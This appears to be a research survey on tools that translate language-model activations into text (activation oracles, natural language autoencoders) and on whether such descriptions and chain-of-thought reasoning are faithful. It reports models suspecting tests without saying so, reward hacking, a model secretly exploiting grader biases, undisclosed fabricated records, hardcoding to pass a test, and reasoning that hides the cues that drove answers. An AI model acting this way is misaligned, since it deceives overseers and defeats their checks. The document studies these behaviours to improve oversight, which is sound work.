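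Activation Oracles often guess when they should express doubt. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) found that an oracle could barely tell whether a model was about to answer A or B, and that it made up answers to arithmetic problems regardless of the problem. Part of the trouble is that oracles are biased towards answering "no". *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) tested an oracle on whether a model was being sycophantic. Its answers were right only 50% of the time, but it gave "yes" a higher probability for a sycophantic case than for a non-sycophantic one 83% of the time.

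Bauer and colleagues also wrote better training questions. They split a model's written reasoning in two and asked questions about the second part that the text of the first part didn't settle. This was the largest single improvement they found. For factual questions, they recommend asking repeatedly and keeping only answers that most samples agree on. In their Taboo test, requiring eight of ten samples to agree raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left answers for only 19.4% of the items.

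### How a natural language autoencoder works

All of these methods need questions whose answers researchers already know, but nobody has such answers for what a model represents beyond its text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses the activation itself as the known answer. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) pairs a verbaliser with a reconstructor, which turns the verbaliser's text back into an activation. The reconstructor receives only the text, so it can't succeed unless the text carries information about the activation.

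The verbaliser has the same architecture as the target model. Its prompt asks it to explain a vector and contains a special token where the vector belongs. The software scales the activation to a fixed length and substitutes it for that token's usual starting vector. In the open models this length is large, which may help the activation pass through the early layers without much change. The verbaliser then samples a description a few short paragraphs long, so the same activation can receive different descriptions on different runs.

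The reconstructor is a copy of the target model that stops at layer $\ell$, the layer the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map plus a constant converts its vector at the last token into a guess at the original activation. If $V$ is the verbaliser, $R$ the reconstructor and $z$ a description, training minimises the average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

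Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this error with the error from always guessing the mean activation $\bar{h}$:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Suppose there are two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and guessing the mean for both gives a squared error of 0.5 each. If the reconstructor instead produces (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), the squared error is 0.18 each, and the FVE is 1 − 0.18/0.5 = 0.64.

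Training directly from copies of the target model doesn't work, because the verbaliser has never received an activation as input and writes nonsense when given one. The experimenters therefore gave it a warm start. They cut off passages at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the features a language model would probably be "thinking about" as it predicted what came next. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activations at the cut-off points, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. After this stage, the FVE was usually 0.3 to 0.4. Claude saw only the text, not the activations, so its summaries are guesses about the target model.

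Reinforcement learning then trains the verbaliser with a reward instead of the summaries. For each activation, the verbaliser writes several descriptions, and the reconstructor turns each into a guess at the activation. If one description leads to an error of 0.2 and another to 0.4, training makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions like the one with the smaller error. The same step trains the reconstructor to make better guesses from these descriptions. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, this stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

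### What the objective leaves open

The text affects the loss only through the activation that the reconstructor produces from it. A private code or a false sentence would therefore do as well as a true English description if the reconstructor could recover the activation from it equally well. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The warm start and a penalty for moving too far from the initial verbaliser keep the text readable, but neither rewards it for being true, so good reconstruction doesn't establish what a description means.

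The verbaliser could also succeed by copying the prompt. NLA descriptions sometimes quote it word for word, but they can't reproduce all of it because they are under 500 tokens long and the training passages were longer.

Reinforcement learning removes text that doesn't help the reconstructor. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) describes an NLA trained for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, using warm-start summaries that all ended with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbaliser learned to repeat the sentence. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, it had disappeared from all the descriptions, probably because they had a strict length limit and a sentence that never varies gives the reconstructor no information about a particular activation. A false claim that varies with the activation could survive, because the reconstructor can use it.

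### Editing a description to change behaviour

If a description captures something that the model uses, then editing the description and translating it back should change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, before Claude Opus 4.6 had written the next line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The experimenters changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, "habit" to "house", and "carrot" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the original activation:

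$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}}), \qquad h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

Taking the difference cancels much of the error that the reconstructor makes in both versions. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

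Replacing the entire activation with the reconstruction from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same method reliably produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, using an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located rhyme planning. The choice of layer may therefore partly explain why the method failed in Opus.

The vector could have made "mouse" more likely simply because the edited text contained that word. Another experiment is harder to explain this way. The prompt asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but also contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, while the NLA's descriptions did mention that even numbers would earn one. The experimenters changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of the activation at the end of the code, and steered with the average difference at that position. The model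 then gave odd numbers much more often than it did with random vectors, and it still always answered with a number.

The edit added neither "odd" nor any odd number to the text, so it seems to have changed something that the choice of number depends on. The random vectors don't rule out a broader effect, though. A vector for "penalty" might make the model more likely to follow instructions in general, including the user's request for an odd number. The behaviour also depended on the size of the reward and could not be reproduced through the public version of the model.

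Both experiments test one of the squares from the discussion of structure, since an edit to the words has a matching effect on the model. They test the reconstructor at least as much as the verbaliser, because if the reconstructor has learned good directions for "rabbit" and "mouse", the difference may have the intended effect on the model even if much of the original description is false.

### Checking the descriptions

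Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions contained a private code by rewriting them. If the reconstructor relied on unusual word choices or the order of the paragraphs, a rewrite with the same meaning should ruin the reconstruction. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French each lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Shortening them to two or three sentences lowered it substantially, but shortening also removes ordinary information. These tests make a code based on exact wording unlikely, but they wouldn't detect a consistent false statement, because translation would preserve it.

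The descriptions also agreed well with the output of sparse autoencoders, an older tool that breaks an activation down into a small number of learned features. But the features tend to stand for broad concepts, and NLA claims are often more specific. A feature for Korean history can support a claim about a Korean king without showing that the claim names the right king. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave feature vectors to an open NLA's verbaliser, which produced reasonable labels for some of them. When given an existing label, the reconstructor almost never recovered the feature's vector. Lin and Chanin regard these tests as informal and suspect that the comparison of vectors was flawed.

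Many of the specific claims are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this using claims about the text the target model had been reading, since these can be checked against the text. They used another model to split each description into claims and check them. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about a text's theme were correct, compared with 28% of claims about a named person or thing and 24% of claims about other details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA's description included a real historical source that the passage didn't mention.

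The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning, even as reconstruction improved. In the Qwen2.5-7B replication, the share of correct claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end. The two projects used different judges and scoring rules, so their levels of accuracy aren't directly comparable.

Readers can use repetition as a rough guide to whether a claim in a description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the last ten positions of each text separately and found that claims from the last position were more likely to be true if they also appeared at earlier ones. On average, deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. They advise reading NLA descriptions for recurring themes and checking anything important by another method.

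Such a check succeeded for an early version of Opus 4.6 that occasionally answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had a question translated into English but an answer left in its original language, and they later found such examples.

These accuracy figures all cover claims about the text, but people mostly want an NLA for its claims about the model. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) judges faithfulness one claim at a time, requiring each claim to be true of the activation and grounded in it. An NLA can name the wrong king and still be right that the model is about to quote a chronicle, or name the right king and be wrong about the quotation.

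One way to test claims about a model is to build one with a known secret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Haiku 3.5 that secretly exploited its graders' biases, like the model in the J-lens test. An AI agent investigated it without access to its training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agent found the underlying motive in 12 to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. This required an NLA for a layer just before the middle of the network. The text from an NLA for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but not the graders.

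In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used Taboo models for a similar purpose. They subtracted the original model's activation from that of the secret-keeping model and had a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models. Training the NLA further with reinforcement learning on such differences improved the results, including for models left out of that training.

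### Suspecting a test without saying so

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves as it would in real use, and a model that recognises a test may behave better. Developers can check its written reasoning for suspicion, but a model may suspect a test without writing that down. In one transcript of a test where Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer and didn't, its reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA's description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

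Researchers can check a description's claims about the prompt against the prompt itself, but they have no independent record of whether the model represented the situation as a test. The model's own statements can't serve as that record, because the purpose is to catch suspicions it doesn't state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed the situation in three ways that should make suspicion more or less likely, and checked whether the NLA's descriptions changed to match. They took descriptions at 50 random positions in each response and counted the response as suspicious if at least one description referred to an evaluation.

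The descriptions indicated that the model suspected it was being tested in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions in coding. The rate was 26% on problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but less than 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. The model never voiced this suspicion in the destructive coding test. The rate was above 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never said it was being tested.

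The experimenters also steered the model with a vector made by comparing a prompt that announced a test with a similar one that didn't. Adding the vector raised the measured rate in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made the compound. The rate fell or stayed the same in every case, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

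These results show that the descriptions respond to something connected with being tested, but they are weaker evidence that the model had concluded it was in a test. SWE-bench problems have a recognisable format, and a verbaliser that detects this format in an activation could supply the word "evaluation" from its own knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbaliser might draw its own inferences, though they think it has less opportunity to do so from one activation than the model would have if asked about the whole transcript. Steering avoids the format problem because the task stays the same. But the steering vector came from a prompt about testing, so the verbaliser only had to recognise what the experimenters had added.

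The percentages also depend on the counting rule. If one description in a thousand mentioned an evaluation by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, about 5% of responses would count as suspicious, because $1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.05$. The rule can also miss suspicion. In the blackmail test, the measured rate was lower than the rate of openly stated suspicion, apparently because the 50 positions rarely fell near the relevant sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare sets of transcripts.

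### Reducing false claims

Zhao and colleagues tried to reduce invented content by using separate models to read an activation and to answer questions about it. In their method, AVPO (Activation Verbalization through Preference Optimization), the first model reconstructs the source text from the activation without seeing any question. The second model answers questions using only the reconstructed text. If an answer is wrong, a person can check whether the information was already missing from that text.

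The reconstructing model first learns to reproduce the source text word for word. It then writes eight versions for each activation, and a reward picks out the preferred and rejected ones for direct preference optimisation. The standard reward is

$$0.35\,G + 0.35\,D + 0.30\,A$$

where $G$ and $D$ measure how well the text supports answers about the gist and a detail, and $A$ measures how well its names and numbers match those in the source. A version that conveys the gist perfectly, misses the detail and scores 0.5 on names and numbers would receive 0.35 + 0 + 0.15 = 0.5.

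When a small Qwen model read activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the combined score for gist and detail rose from 0.389 to 0.624. The best competing method scored 0.492, in a comparison that included Activation Oracles and LatentQA but no NLA. Further training on the preferred versions alone barely helped, so most of the gain came from contrasting good versions with bad ones.

The effect on invented details was clearest in one-sentence summaries of patient records, a kind of text not used in training. In this test, Llama read its own activations. UAV is another verbaliser trained on questions.

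| Method | Correct name | Invented name | Age within two years | Correct sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAV | 8% | 87% | 32% | 100% |
| Activation Oracle | 1% | 99% | 33% | 99% |
| LatentQA | 9% | 90% | 39% | 100% |
| AVPO before preference training | 0% | 6% | 49% | 96% |
| AVPO after four rounds | 3% | 10% | 27% | 70% |
| Answers without any text | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% |

AVPO mostly left the name out, while the other methods made one up. It did so even before preference training, so the improvement probably comes from not being asked for a name. Preference training made the answers about age and sex worse, and the answers about sex were no better than those given without any text. After four rounds, it had also raised the share of reconstructions in the main test that consisted largely of repeated phrases from less than 1% to 28%.

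AVPO rewards a verbaliser for being faithful to the source text, so a perfect verbaliser would return the prompt, which someone investigating a model usually already has. The method could make verbalisers more careful about names and dates without making them better at describing a plan or suspicion that isn't in the prompt.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied that harder problem using an NLA for Qwen3-8B. They asked Qwen to identify an essay writer's native language, a book's period and a blogger's age group. For nearly every wording of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. A verbaliser can therefore reveal information that the target model doesn't report when asked, although a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, could infer much of it from the text.

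To reduce false claims, the researchers added a reward for accuracy, judged by Opus 4.8. Applying it throughout training made the descriptions vague. For an announcement from a Korean language programme, the ordinary NLA had wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the one trained with the reward mentioned an "academic event or presentation announcement". Applying the reward only for the last 50 steps made claims about the text substantially more accurate with little loss of detail, though the NLA became less sensitive to injected concepts. The judge ignored claims about the model's inner state because it could not check them, so the reward did not directly train the verbaliser to make those claims more accurate.

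Bazzani and Mossing also gave the verbaliser activations from 28 layers and a summary of earlier positions. This improved its results on several tests, but did not help it tell whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suspect that an activation may hold little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

Every test score improved over the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, reconstruction continued to improve, but the descriptions became less useful for working out how Qwen had solved a mathematics problem or when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbaliser was replacing information useful to an investigator with information more useful to the reconstructor.

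## Why accurate reconstruction does not make a description true

In Bazzani and Mossing's training runs, reconstruction kept improving after the descriptions had become less useful to an investigator. Training rewards a verbaliser for helping the reconstructor, but people reading its text need to know whether its claims are true. For example, researchers who audited Claude Opus 4.8 during its training used NLAs to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader. Neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading, so the transcripts couldn't confirm what the NLAs described.

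In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) proved that no reconstruction score guarantees that readers can tell true descriptions from false ones. He then measured how well readers can tell them apart.

### Two games with the same speaker

The argument uses referential games, which come from research on how agents develop a shared language. In these games, a speaker sees a target and sends a message, and a listener acts on the message. The philosopher David Lewis devised the original version to show that the players' convention determines what a signal means.

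In a generative game, the listener tries to rebuild the target and is scored on how close the result is. NLA training is a generative game in which the verbaliser is the speaker and the reconstructor is the listener. In a discriminative game, the listener has to pick the target from a set of candidates. This is closer to what someone overseeing a model does. For example, they might want a description that shows whether the model believes a test passed or believes it failed.

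Training rewards the verbaliser only for descriptions that help rebuild the activation. The reward doesn't depend on whether a description rules out a competing account, and the verbaliser isn't given the accounts that a reader will later compare. The description "The model is considering a test result" may help rebuild the activation, but it can fit two competing accounts equally well.

### Swapping two words

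Suppose a model has only two states, and an NLA has a one-word description for each. Someone then swaps the two words in the verbaliser and makes the reconstructor swap them back before it rebuilds the state.

| Actual state | Original word | Rebuilt state | Swapped word | Rebuilt state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), test passed | "passed" | (1, 0) | "failed" | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1), test failed | "failed" | (0, 1) | "passed" | (0, 1) |

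Reconstruction is perfect in both versions, but anyone who takes the swapped words at face value is wrong every time.

The same works for any one-to-one relabelling $\sigma$ of the texts a verbaliser can write. The relabelled verbaliser writes $\sigma(z)$ where the original $V$ wrote $z$, and the reconstructor $R$ first applies the inverse, $\sigma^{-1}$. The two changes cancel:

$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V$$

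Every score that depends only on the input and output activations, including the FVE, therefore stays the same. But what a reader learns from the text can change completely, because reading the relabelled text with an ordinary dictionary is equivalent to reading the original text with a scrambled one. The reader's understanding depends on whether the verbaliser's convention matches their own, which the reconstruction score does not measure.

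This proves that a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that a description is true. It doesn't show that real NLAs swap their words, and their warm start on English summaries makes a wholesale swap unlikely. Denamganaï also notes that better reconstruction might still correlate with truer text among the NLAs people train, though this has to be tested empirically.

### Starting from false descriptions

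*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this by replacing the summaries used for the warm start with false statements that Claude wrote about related topics for each passage. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. After the warm start, the NLA trained on false statements had an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for a normal one. Reinforcement learning then almost closed the gap, raising the first to 0.68 and the normal one to 0.70. A judge rated 0.7% of the claims from the NLA trained on false statements as plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one.

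A few true words may account for most of the reconstruction accuracy. Claude usually quoted the end of the passage correctly even when it had to invent everything else, and an NLA trained only on the paragraph about the final token reached an FVE of 0.67. The reconstructor may also have learned to use false claims that varied consistently with the passages. Under either explanation, training for reconstruction did very little to make the claims true. The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents, so the exact rates may not hold for larger NLAs.

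Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, followed three open models through ordinary NLA training. As the FVE rose, so did an index that combined claims unsupported by the source text with faults in the writing, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, so these figures don't show that better reconstruction produces false claims, only that it didn't prevent them. In four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. Some of the unsupported claims could still be true of the model's processing, which can't be checked against the source text.

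The descriptions were still informative. A separate model that saw only a description could pick the passage's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. In one example, the source said that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description instead gave several invented names as his real name, including Kristopher Ellis, but a reader would learn that the passage was about to reveal someone's real name.

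Lek and colleagues also found that the usual reward can miss useful information. Suppose an activation points right, left, up or down with equal probability, and a description narrows it to "horizontal". The average of right and left is zero, as is the average of all four directions, so the reconstructor's best guess doesn't change and the description gets no reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description. If the noisy copy could have come from either "right" or "up", "horizontal" identifies it as "right", and the description is rewarded. In their three models, this kept much of the gain in information and slowed the growth of false claims. Flow-NLA still rewards a description for helping to predict the activation, so it can still reward false claims that help.

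### A ceiling for facts in the transcript

Denamganaï's other main result limits what a description can add for someone who already has the transcript. Let $Y$ be the truth of a claim that the transcript settles, such as whether the user asked for help with Python. If $T$ is the transcript up to the point where the activation $h$ was recorded, and $Z$ is the description, then

$$I(Y; Z) \leq I(Y; h) \leq I(Y; T)$$

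where $I$ measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The model computes the activation from the transcript, and the verbaliser writes the description from the activation. Each step can lose information about the user's request, but neither can add any. (The proof assumes that the model's weights are independent of the conversation.)

The limit applies to the information present, not to how easily a reader can use it. This is consistent with Bazzani and Mossing's finding that Qwen3-8B could sometimes answer questions about a text better from descriptions of its activations than from the text itself. The text contained the information, but Qwen didn't extract it when asked.

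Claims about processing usually can't be checked from the transcript alone, because what a model computes depends on its weights as well as its input, and a person reading the transcript usually doesn't know what the weights do. For example, an activation can carry traces of a goal that the model acquired in training and that appears nowhere in the conversation. A verbaliser that describes this processing could give an overseer information that the transcript doesn't contain.

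### Recognising the conversation but not the claim

Denamganaï first tested claims that can be checked against the transcript. The test used the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, on 96 real conversations between users and chatbots, and for Gemma-3-12B, on 93. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts of the topic, the genre, the user's actions and the assistant's actions. It then changed one or two claims in each account to produce up to eight false versions. For example, a "reality-shifting adventure" became a "time-traveling adventure". Denamganaï kept a false version only if its new words did not appear in the transcript and a judge who read the transcript preferred the true account regardless of which was shown first.

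Each reader had to rank the true account above its rivals. The score was the share of rivals ranked below it, so guessing would give 0.5. But the edits can leave traces, and a reader might spot the original without any evidence about the conversation. Denamganaï therefore repeated each test with evidence from a different conversation, and used the resulting score as a floor. The gain is the share of the remaining distance that the right evidence covers:

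$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

A language-model judge that read the descriptions of Qwen's activations scored 0.615, which is 12% of the way from the floor of 0.563 to a perfect score.

Telling conversations apart was much easier. When the false options were true accounts of other conversations, readers that used Qwen's activations or their descriptions gained 58 to 74%, apart from one small model that failed. Against close rivals, the gains for Qwen were as follows:

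| Reader and evidence | True account as written | True account paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge with the transcript | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Small entailment model with the transcript | 62.9% | not tested |
| LLM judge with the NLA description | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| The NLA's own reconstructor with the description | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Linear probe on the activation | 17.3% | 4.9% |

The paraphrases matter because a true account shares much of its wording with its rivals. When the wording changed, the gains of the reconstructor and the probe became statistically indistinguishable from zero, so they seem to have depended on phrasing. The LLM judge's small gain remained after paraphrasing. With Gemma's descriptions, the judge gained about 25% on both the original and paraphrased versions.

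Several controls rule out simpler explanations for the low scores. When Denamganaï planted the invented word "zorblax" in both the description and the true account, the judge's score rose to 0.976, so the judge was using the evidence it was given. Qwen's low scores also don't come from a private code between its verbaliser and reconstructor, because Gemma's reconstructor, which had never trained with Qwen's verbaliser, did about as well on Qwen's descriptions as Qwen's own reconstructor. Gemma's verbaliser and reconstructor do seem to share some conventions, since Gemma's reconstructor beat Qwen's by 12 points on the original wording of Gemma's descriptions.

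The near-perfect result for the transcript is partly due to the test's design, because a judge with the transcript had already filtered the rivals. The verbaliser may not be the only source of lost detail. The linear probe also recovered few of the details from a single activation near the end of the conversation, even though different prompts almost always give different states. A better method of reading that activation might have recovered more, but this test can't show how much.

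### Whether a hint caused the answer

A further test concerned how a model had reached its answer, and this time a probe did find the information. Qwen and Gemma answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter and no written reasoning. Some prompts contained a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer D. If a model chose B without the hint and D with it, the hint had caused the answer. For comparison, Denamganaï also tested hints that favoured B, the answer the model had chosen without a hint, and the model kept it. In both cases, the transcript contains a hint followed by the matching letter. Readers could not tell from it whether the hint had changed the answer, because they never saw the run without a hint.

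A reader who knows the subject could cheat by attributing the answer to the hint whenever the hint is wrong. To make this shortcut useless, Denamganaï also scored the readers on questions where every hint was wrong.

A linear probe on the activation just before the answer could tell the two cases apart. Given one case of each kind on a general-knowledge benchmark, it ranked them correctly 73% of the time for Qwen and 87% for Gemma, compared with 50% for guessing. This position gave the best result of nine for Qwen's probe, which inflates its score a little, but Gemma's probe scored higher at the same position.

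The descriptions conveyed almost none of this. No reader of the descriptions gained more than 8% at telling whether the hint had mattered, and the LLM judge gained nothing from Qwen's. None of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They described the question and the moment of answering. The failure therefore extends beyond causes to a fact that was plainly visible in the prompt. Descriptions from another position might have mentioned it.

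The probe had one advantage in this comparison, because it was trained on labelled examples of this exact question, while the verbaliser wrote its description without being given the question. An Activation Oracle given only the prompt "Describe this text" did no better than the NLA. Denamganaï didn't ask the oracle about the hint directly.

Bazzani and Mossing suspected that activations hold little information about what a model would have done without a hint. The probe results count against that as a general explanation, though Bazzani and Mossing used a different task. They marked the correct option in 30 questions and a wrong one in the last, so the model had to infer what the mark meant.

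Bazzani and Mossing also report that when a broken tool made a clerical task impossible, Qwen3-8B sometimes made up a record without disclosing it. Some descriptions of its activations during the task contained phrases such as "mock license records". This suggests that a description can sometimes reveal a fabrication that the model's output doesn't disclose. However, Bazzani and Mossing didn't use these results to compare NLAs because they varied so much between training runs.

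### The verbaliser's own knowledge

If an activation doesn't supply a detail, the verbaliser may identify the subject and fill in the detail from what it learned in training. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* aims to separate information that comes from the activation from information the verbaliser already had.

The researchers first tested whether a verbaliser could succeed by recovering the prompt. They trained a model to turn activations back into text, then had an ordinary model answer questions from that text. When given the activations for a whole prompt, this method matched a LatentQA verbaliser on most of the tasks. A verbaliser could therefore succeed on such tasks without using anything the target model had added to the prompt.

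The researchers then trained target models on facts about invented people. When the facts fitted the associations of a person's name, the verbaliser named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, so that names were no longer a clue to the country, its accuracy fell to 3%. Its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones that the target had learned. When the countries and foods were made up, the verbaliser got nothing right, although the target had learned those facts too.

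In the reverse test, the verbaliser had knowledge of made-up facts that the target model had never encountered. When given the target's activations, it named these facts between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the category. Each category had at most ten possible answers, so some of these would be lucky guesses, but a faithful verbaliser should not have produced such answers at all.

The Activation Oracles described earlier, which had much broader training, did recover some facts about fictional people that were absent from the prompt, so these results don't show that every verbaliser answers only from its own knowledge. NLAs carry a related risk, because the verbaliser starts as a copy of the target and shares most of its knowledge. If a description correctly states something that both models know, that doesn't show the target was using it at that moment. Denamganaï's experiments don't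 show whether the target was using the information or the verbaliser supplied it, either.

### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld distinguish a description's sufficiency, which means that it contains enough to recover the activation, from its descriptive faithfulness, which means that its claims about the activation are true. Suppose a description includes two claims, that the activation responds to apologetic words such as "sorry" and that the model is using it to make bad news sound gentler. If the first claim is enough to rebuild the activation, the second, which characterises the activation's role, could be missing or false without affecting the reconstruction score.

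A description can also be true without explaining anything. When Claude Haiku 3.5 names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it represents Texas before answering "Austin". "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first indicates how the model arrived at Texas. Researchers confirmed that the model uses this intermediate step by replacing its Texas feature with one for California, after which it answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld think an explanation should be tested in this way, because a wrong one would have failed.

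Their example is a limiting case, and they acknowledge that a characterising clause will often affect the reconstruction. They argue that such a clause raises the score by moving the vector closer to its target, whether or not the clause is true. They cite Anthropic's experiments with deleting claims as support. Deleting a false claim related to the passage harmed reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated false one, as expected if closeness matters. Deleting true claims did the most harm on average, so the score has some connection with truth. But all the deleted claims were about the input text, and nobody has run the same test on claims about what a state does.

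The strongest evidence that the descriptions are true comes from experiments in which editing them changed a model's rhymes and, when a reward was changed to a penalty, its choice of numbers. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edited word may select a different region of activation space, so that the model responds as it would to a prompt that mentioned a penalty. They argue that the experiment shows the internal state influences the choice, but not whether that state is a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers.

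This reply is right about the word "belief", but it is consistent with the finding that behaviour changed as the edited description implied. That finding is evidence about what the state does, and it came from steering the model, not from the reconstruction score. The edits therefore support some descriptions, but the objection to the score still applies.

The argument is stronger for descriptions that say the model suspects it is being tested. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that only tracks whether prompts look artificial could have passed all of Anthropic's checks on the descriptions that mentioned evaluation.

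### What could certify a description

As a remedy, Denamganaï proposes training for the discriminative game by adding a reward for descriptions that favour a true account over similar false ones, but hasn't yet tried it. The false accounts would need careful design. A vague account such as "the model is processing text" is true of every activation, so a reward for truth alone would encourage empty descriptions. If all the labels come from transcripts, the verbaliser may learn to report the transcript more accurately without becoming more reliable about plans or motives.

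To test claims about processing, experimenters need labels from the model's behaviour. The run without a hint provides one, because it shows what the model would have done without it. Denamganaï also proposes steering the model into two different internal states while keeping the transcript identical. Someone with only the transcript could then do no better than chance, so any better result would have to come from the activations. Experimenters would still have to confirm that steering produced the intended state and include comparison cases that separate rival interpretations, as Singh and colleagues did by adding trials that altered only the prompt.

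Šekrst and Geld suggest building on the editing method to test individual claims. An investigator changes the characterising clause and passes both versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstructed vector barely changes, the reconstruction score doesn't support the clause, and the investigator marks it as unverified. If the vector does change, the investigator steers the model with the difference between the two vectors and checks whether its behaviour changes as the edited clause implies. The investigator should commit to a prediction before steering, and it must be specific enough to fail.

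They would also have NLAs report identifying claims separately from characterising claims, along with the error rate for the claims that someone can check. That rate would serve as a minimum estimate of the error rate for the rest. Even this minimum is uncertain, because a verbaliser may make mistakes about a model's motives less often than about names and dates.

A more general test is whether descriptions help people predict what a model will do when its prompt changes. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues that ran this test on several methods for reading activations, including NLAs. None of the methods led to better predictions than the transcript alone.

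## How far written reasoning follows the internal process

A model takes each word of its chain of thought back in as input and computes the rest of its answer partly from it. Researchers can therefore test written reasoning by changing the words and checking whether the answer changes. This test doesn't work for a verbaliser's description, because the description has no effect on the computation it describes.

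### Text that is both output and input

Written reasoning can be necessary for what a model does and still omit the main reason for it. Suppose an agent has to make a failing test pass. It writes "The function should return 42 for this input" and then writes a function that always returns 42. The sentence expresses something about the model's state at that moment. It also becomes part of the input to every later state, so without it the model might have written different code. But it leaves out that the model picked 42 because that is the only value the test checks for.

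A model's answer can depend on information that its written reasoning leaves out, because attention at every step can also draw on the prompt and on lower-layer activations from earlier positions, including activations that never affected any written word. Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning and whether that reasoning mentions what the answer depends on are therefore separate questions, and most tests cover only one of them.

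### Planted hints

In the best-known test of omission, the experimenter adds a cue to the prompt. If the model changes its answer to match the cue, the experimenter knows one cause of the answer and can check whether the reasoning mentions it.

Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added biasing cues to the prompts they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 reasoning tasks. For one cue, they reordered the options in the example questions so that the right answer was always A. The cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, yet of 426 explanations they reviewed that supported the biased answer, only one mentioned the cue. Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* with models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint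 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%.

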